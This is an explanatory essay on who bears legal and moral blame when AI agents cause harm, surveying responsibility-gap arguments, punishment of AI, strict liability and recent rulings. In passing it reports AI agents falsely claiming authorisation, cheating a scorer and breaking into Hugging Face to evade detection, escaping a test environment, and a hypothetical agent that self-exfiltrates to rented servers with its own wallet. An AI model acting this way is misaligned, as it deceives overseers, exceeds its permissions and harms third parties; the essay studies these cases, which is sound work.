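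They also sketch how a court could decide what a system knew. It would look for several tendencies together, such as saying that a claim is true when asked, relying on it, and changing plans on learning that it is false. This test would be hard to apply to Opus 4.7, which usually said it was authorised and then, when researchers asked by whom, conceded that it was not.

Two further objections to punishing an AI system concern the people behind it. The first is that if a person is always at fault, there is no need to punish the machine. Abbott and Sarch answer that a legal system that tracked down every momentary lapse by every programmer would be intolerably invasive. The second is that it may seem unfair for an innocent owner to lose the system. But most punishments hurt innocent people, including the children of those who go to prison.

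Punishing AI is coherent up to this point, but it fails in comparison with the alternatives. Punishing AI would require courts to develop a new theory of machine states of mind and legislatures to make AI systems legal persons. Abbott and Sarch fear that such persons would gradually acquire rights, as companies have, and that people would trust machines too much if the state treated them as responsible. They think that giving a designated human or company new duties, with penalties for neglecting them, would achieve most of the same benefits. They would also add wider civil liability or a compensation fund like the American one for rare vaccine injuries.

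Abbott and Sarch's conclusion holds up well, and one of their own premises supports it more strongly than they say. If the main benefit of punishing a program is deterring the people behind it, penalising those people is simpler. The argument about culpability is less secure as an answer to whether an agent deserves blame, because they deliberately define legal culpability so that it doesn't require moral responsibility.

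### Retraining, withdrawal and punishment

OpenAI deactivated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but this was not punishment under the definition Abbott and Sarch take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under that definition, a legal authority must impose something normally considered unpleasant on an offender for breaking legal rules. OpenAI is not a legal authority, and it switched off a dangerous product, as a manufacturer might recall a faulty kettle.

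A court order to delete a model would come closer to punishment, but it is unclear whether deletion can be unpleasant for a model. Abbott and Sarch reply that a punishment need only be *normally* unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted, and his imprisonment was still a punishment. They also consider an idea they find in Philippa Foot's work, that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it functions, even though it feels nothing. Deletion might be bad for a program in the same way. Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests in the relevant sense, since they have no beliefs or desires. On his view, deleting a model that lacks beliefs and desires is like confiscating a tree because a man fell to his death from it, as was done in medieval England.

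If AI agents have interests, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some may, punishing them becomes harder to justify. Abbott and Sarch say the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve doesn't obviously protect AI systems, because these systems aren't conscious and have no wellbeing. A system that could suffer would have a claim to that protection, and a court would then have to decide whether it was morally culpable before harming it.

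Punishment also gives the offender a reason to stop, which a thief facing prison can accept or reject, whereas retraining adjusts the numbers inside a model until it behaves differently, without needing it to accept any reason. This is closer to correcting a patient's brain chemistry, and it may work better than punishment. We would retrain a dangerous model whether or not it was to blame, so there is no point in asking what it deserves.

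Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2015) that people, companies and AI systems all have goals, and that punishment works by interfering with those goals. A fine, for example, hurts a company because the company's goal is to make money. Abbott and Sarch doubted that the AI systems of their day would respond to punishment, but accepted that a system could be built that would. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents in 2026 suggests that Kaplan was partly right. They expected a penalty from a scorer they had imagined, and this changed what they did, but they kept cheating and broke into a company to find out how to avoid being caught.

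### A chatbot that could not answer for its owner

Companies have a motive to say that their software is responsible for what it does. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrongly said that travellers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline refused to pay the difference, which was $880 according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024).

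Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

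The decision doesn't bind other courts, it concerned careless advice rather than a crime, and the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers. Air Canada would therefore have had to pay Moffatt even if the chatbot had been fully culpable, and the chatbot had no money to pay him itself.

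## What follows if no one is fully culpable

Suppose Andrew was only slightly careless, Anthropic and Steinberger took reasonable precautions, and the agent can't deserve blame. A person who knowingly took a stranger's place on a waiting list to help a friend would deserve a fair amount of blame, but here nobody deserves that much. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although no one meets the conditions for it.

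### Machines that nobody controls

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the best-known argument that such gaps exist:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine controls what it does, and passes this control to the operator through a manual that describes how the machine will behave.
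3. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it works, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses an important meeting because a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so such a mistake is not an ordinary defect.

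The third step fits Andrew's agent less well than it fits the lift. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after its release, so Anthropic could test the same model that Andrew later used. Nobody could have tested it on every website, but Anthropic had already seen it use somebody else's login token. Matthias thinks that such statistical knowledge doesn't help because it can't rule out a particular error, but control doesn't require that certainty. A quarry owner whose blasts break windows every month can't claim that the damage is beyond his control just because he can't predict which window the next blast will break.

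### A robot that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes chooses the wrong targets, and a machine that makes its own decisions will inevitably make some they didn't predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

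The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But Sparrow thinks that the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. He also rules out blaming the aircraft, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer. He compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to be in control but is too young to bear the blame. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

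Sparrow's argument assumes that when one agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, but this isn't true of people. If a commander puts a soldier who is known for shooting prisoners in charge of a prison camp, both are to blame for the next shooting, even though the soldier chose to fire. The example of child soldiers also counts against Sparrow, since most people blame a commander more for sending children to fight than for sending adults. He could reply that the commander is to blame for sending them but not for each killing. The dispute would then be about how much of the later harm a person can be blamed for because of an earlier choice.

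### Blame for the earlier choice

A man who is too drunk to steer has little control over his car when he hits a cyclist. We still blame him for the crash because he had control when he ordered his fourth drink with the car keys in his pocket. Many critics of the responsibility gap apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that even if nobody controlled what an agent did, somebody chose to run it. Matthias allows for something like this when he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, though he treats it as a separate point.

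Blame can be traced back to a person only if they could have foreseen roughly what would happen. In the gym case, Andrew could have foreseen roughly what his second request would lead to, but hardly what his first would. For the second, he still deserves less blame than someone who knowingly cancelled the booking, but only slightly less, because the harm was small.

The most important choice in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's decision to restart its tests. If the people who approved it were reckless, they deserve serious blame. Otherwise, there may have been only smaller mistakes by many people. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when large teams build a machine and no member controls the result, each member's share of the blame may be too small to match the harm.

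When several people cause a harm together, each can be to blame for all of it, as when three people deliberately push a car off a cliff. But minor faults by many people don't add up to one serious fault. If forty engineers each overlook something minor, none of them has done anything as bad as breaking into a company on purpose. In that case Danaher is right that there is a mismatch. Bridges and ferries can fail in the same way, but the mismatch is more striking with an AI agent because the harm looks like somebody's deliberate act.

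Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new technology. Holding someone responsible includes asking for explanations and demanding changes, which the stranger could do even if Andrew had an excellent excuse. But flexibility doesn't ensure that anyone deserves blame. People could also adapt their practices to blame whichever human is nearest, which would close the gap unfairly.

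Another proposal is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would share responsibility along the chain of command. An AI company could name an executive who must answer for what its agents do. She would then have a strong reason to ask about network security. If an agent broke into a hospital, she might have a duty to explain the break-in to the hospital or to resign. But accepting responsibility in advance would not make her as culpable as someone who had ordered the break-in.

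### When an agent organises a crime

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is about agents that hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. This is already possible. On the website RentAHuman, an agent looked for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers to register the company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to find out.

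The paper considers five scenarios and asks who would be criminally liable in each.

| Scenario | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable |
| The user asks for a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely to be liable |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on their intent | Unlikely to be liable |
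| Agents give work to other agents | Depends on the user's intent | Very unlikely to be liable |

The AI agent itself is never liable. The people it hires are liable if they know about the crime, or perhaps if they deliberately avoid finding out. But someone hired only to buy a backpack may not know that it is for a bomb.

The paper assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. It finds that the party is clearly liable in one, that liability depends on the facts in ten, and that the party is not liable in nine. It concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap, but the count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine findings of no liability are for the AI agent itself, and someone still answers for a crime when one party is guilty and the other three are innocent. The paper's conclusion is strongest for the scenarios in which the user had a lawful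 goal or can't be found.

Even the user with a lawful goal avoids liability only for offences that require intent. The investors could probably sue for their money, because many civil claims don't depend on whether the defendant meant any harm. Courts have long dealt with people who hire someone, tell them vaguely to make money and don't ask how. Serious carelessness can also be a crime. In England, someone whose grossly negligent use of an agent killed a person could be charged with manslaughter.

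This reply narrows the gap more for the pyramid scheme than for the gym. Neither England nor Australia has a general offence of careless hacking, and the stranger would have little to sue Andrew for. A place on a waiting list may have no monetary value, and courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes neither injury nor damage to property. The paper also points out that a negligence claim requires the harm to have been foreseeable, which is hard to show when an agent acts unexpectedly. But as more people learn what agents sometimes do, fewer users will be able to say they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

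### Standards that don't depend on intent

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so people could use AI to escape liability under laws that require intent. They would therefore hold an AI program to objective standards of conduct, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible if it fails to meet them.

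In the gym case, the test is whether a careful human assistant would have sent the request. She would not have, because she would have seen that it might remove a real customer and that she could not put the customer back. We can conclude this without deciding whether the agent was trying to help Andrew or testing the system, or whether it had a mind.

But an objective standard can give different results depending on whose conduct we judge. If we judge only Andrew's conduct, he is not liable as long as he was careful. If we judge the agent's conduct and attribute its failure to him, he is liable even if he chose a reliable agent and gave it sensible instructions. The second approach protects strangers better, but it makes him liable for a mistake he did not make.

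Objective standards can be hard even on people who do their best. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and should not suffer for having poor judgment. The court held him to the standard of a prudent person anyway. An elderly user who has never heard of an agent misbehaving could make the same complaint, and unlike the farmer, would have had no warning.

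Ayres and Balkin also mention rules under which courts presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts. These rules resemble Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes. Such a presumption may be acceptable in a dispute about money, but in a criminal trial it would treat a careless person as if they had acted deliberately. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes this intent, because prosecutors must prove it.

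### Punishing the risk

Criminal law can also punish people for the risk they take. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash, pleaded guilty to a similar offence. A prosecutor could use such a law against someone who recklessly ran an agent on a hospital's systems, but not against someone whose agent put only data or gym bookings at risk.

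A legislature could create a similar offence of recklessly running an agent that is likely to break into other people's systems. The forbidden act would be starting the agent, which a human does, so a prosecutor would not have to prove what the agent intended. In OpenAI's case, the prosecutor would need to show that someone who restarted the tests knew there was a substantial risk of another escape and had no good reason to take it. The offence would be complete once the tests restarted, even if no agent escaped.

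This offence would fit what people did better than a hacking charge would. It would also treat people who take the same risk alike, instead of punishing only those who happen to cause harm. But people could be punished when nothing bad has happened, for a judgment about risk on which experts might disagree. Researchers who test dangerous models for good reasons might give up useful work. A legislature could reduce these problems by limiting the offence to large risks and publishing clear rules for testing. Andrew probably should not face such a charge, because a place on a pilates waiting list is too minor a matter for a criminal court.

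### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for harm even if they were not careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests England's Animals Act 1971 as a model. The Act makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, however well the keeper guarded it. A user could similarly be the "keeper" of an agent. For animals that are not usually dangerous, liability can depend on whether the keeper knew about that animal's habits. A similar rule would treat Andrew more strictly after the early bookings than before them.

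Strict liability is easier to defend for compensation than for punishment. When an agent destroys a stranger's files, someone has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to choose the company that profits from the agent than the stranger, who had no say in it. The company can also insure itself and include the cost in its prices. No one has to be punished, however, and convicting a company that took every reasonable precaution would be unjust and would not undo the harm. This is a reason to reject the paper's proposal for strict liability offences against developers whose agents cause large-scale harm, even though such offences would make developers more careful.

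Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose even strict civil liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Anat Lior of Drexel University says a court can sometimes infer negligence from the event itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, nobody needs to examine its software to conclude that something was wrong. The same inference seems reasonable when an agent leaves a sealed test environment, especially because the developer has the records that could disprove it.

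California has taken a smaller step by removing one defence through a bill, AB 316. The bill followed cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office. It became *Civil Code section 1714.46*, on which the first lawsuit against OpenAI relies. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it would cover a Californian in Andrew's position as well as a company. Defendants may still argue that other people were at fault, so he could blame the gym's software supplier for its missing check.

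Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could no longer defend itself by saying that the lift acted on its own, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen what the lift would learn, which is the third step of Matthias's argument. The law therefore removes a bad excuse without creating much unfairness, but it doesn't guarantee that a victim will be paid.

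English lawyers have reached similar conclusions without a new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce, which a senior judge chairs, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but courts may find it persuasive. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies it to the Hugging Face break-in and concludes that "autonomy does not create a liability vacuum".

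Matthias thought that the more a machine does by itself, the less responsible its maker is. But according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks that a developer is more likely to be liable when a system can do more without human input. Both views are understandable, because autonomy makes it harder for the developer to predict particular acts but also leaves less for the user to decide, so the developer's choices explain more of what happens. The taskforce also limits this liability. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harm that they could not foresee.

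The statement also leaves a difference between liability for employees and liability for AI agents. If an employee carelessly deletes a stranger's files while doing his job, his employer usually has to pay, even if it supervised him well. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that this rule, vicarious liability, doesn't cover AI systems. If a firm's AI agent deletes the files, the stranger may have to prove that the firm itself was careless. Ayres and Balkin object to this kind of result because they think people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a machine.

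### Agents with no owner

All of these rules require someone who can be sued or prosecuted. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that someone starts on a laptop or in a laboratory. Lucy moves its money into a digital wallet that nobody else controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running there. Lopez says that nobody has documented such an agent, but that existing technology would allow it.

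A human would still have started Lucy, and if that person made it easy for the agent to escape, we could trace blame back to them. The main difficulty is finding them. The Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November 2026, is meant to make agents traceable, much as domain names and security certificates help people check who runs a website. But neither an agent that has left its owner nor a criminal who wants to remain anonymous has to register.

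The person who started Lucy might turn out to have taken every reasonable precaution, or to have died years ago. Lucy would then be a real gap in responsibility, but a victim could still receive compensation. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that pays people injured by untraceable drivers, and AI companies could fund a similar scheme. They would be paying for agents that were not theirs, which is unfair to the careful companies, but the cost to each would be small. A fund would not stop Lucy, but the people who run the server would be best placed to do so, since they could switch Lucy off once they knew about it. If they knew and kept taking the money, they would deserve blame too.

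### Victims who want someone to blame

Danaher thinks strict liability or insurance funds can fairly easily fill gaps in compensation. He is more concerned about what he calls the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment. He cites experiments suggesting people punish according to how much they think an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

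The retribution gap is not an injustice in itself. As Danaher acknowledges, if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat. In the gym case, this would probably be Andrew, because he is the easiest person to identify. In a large company, it might be the engineer who restarted a test her managers had approved.

People could also take out their anger on the machine, like the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Danaher's example, who beats his broken-down car with a branch. It would be a mistake to encourage this with AI, even though it might relieve people's feelings. Danaher warns that companies could avoid blame by designing robots to attract it. He cites a 2006 study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, and less when it explained what it was doing. A humanlike manner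 or a good explanation doesn't show that a machine deserves more or less blame, but an agent that apologises well could draw attention away from the company that trained it.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever patient she chooses, and leaving the choice to a machine might be a relief. This is plausible for choices that somebody has to make, but it doesn't apply to the break-ins, because nobody needed to hack Hugging Face.

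Matthias now puts more emphasis on power. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can treat compensation as a business expense, so paying it may not change the company's behavior much. Courts can respond by imposing larger penalties or ordering the company to change how it tests its models, and they can do either without finding anyone fully culpable.

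Victims often want an explanation as well. Sparrow says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. The stranger at the gym might want to hear from Andrew, and Hugging Face's staff might want to know why OpenAI restarted its tests. A settlement that keeps the company's records secret would compensate victims without giving them an explanation. If the records showed that managers had known the agents would probably escape, compensation alone would let those managers off too lightly. If they showed only ordinary mistakes, a court would be right not to punish anyone, even though some victims would still want it to.
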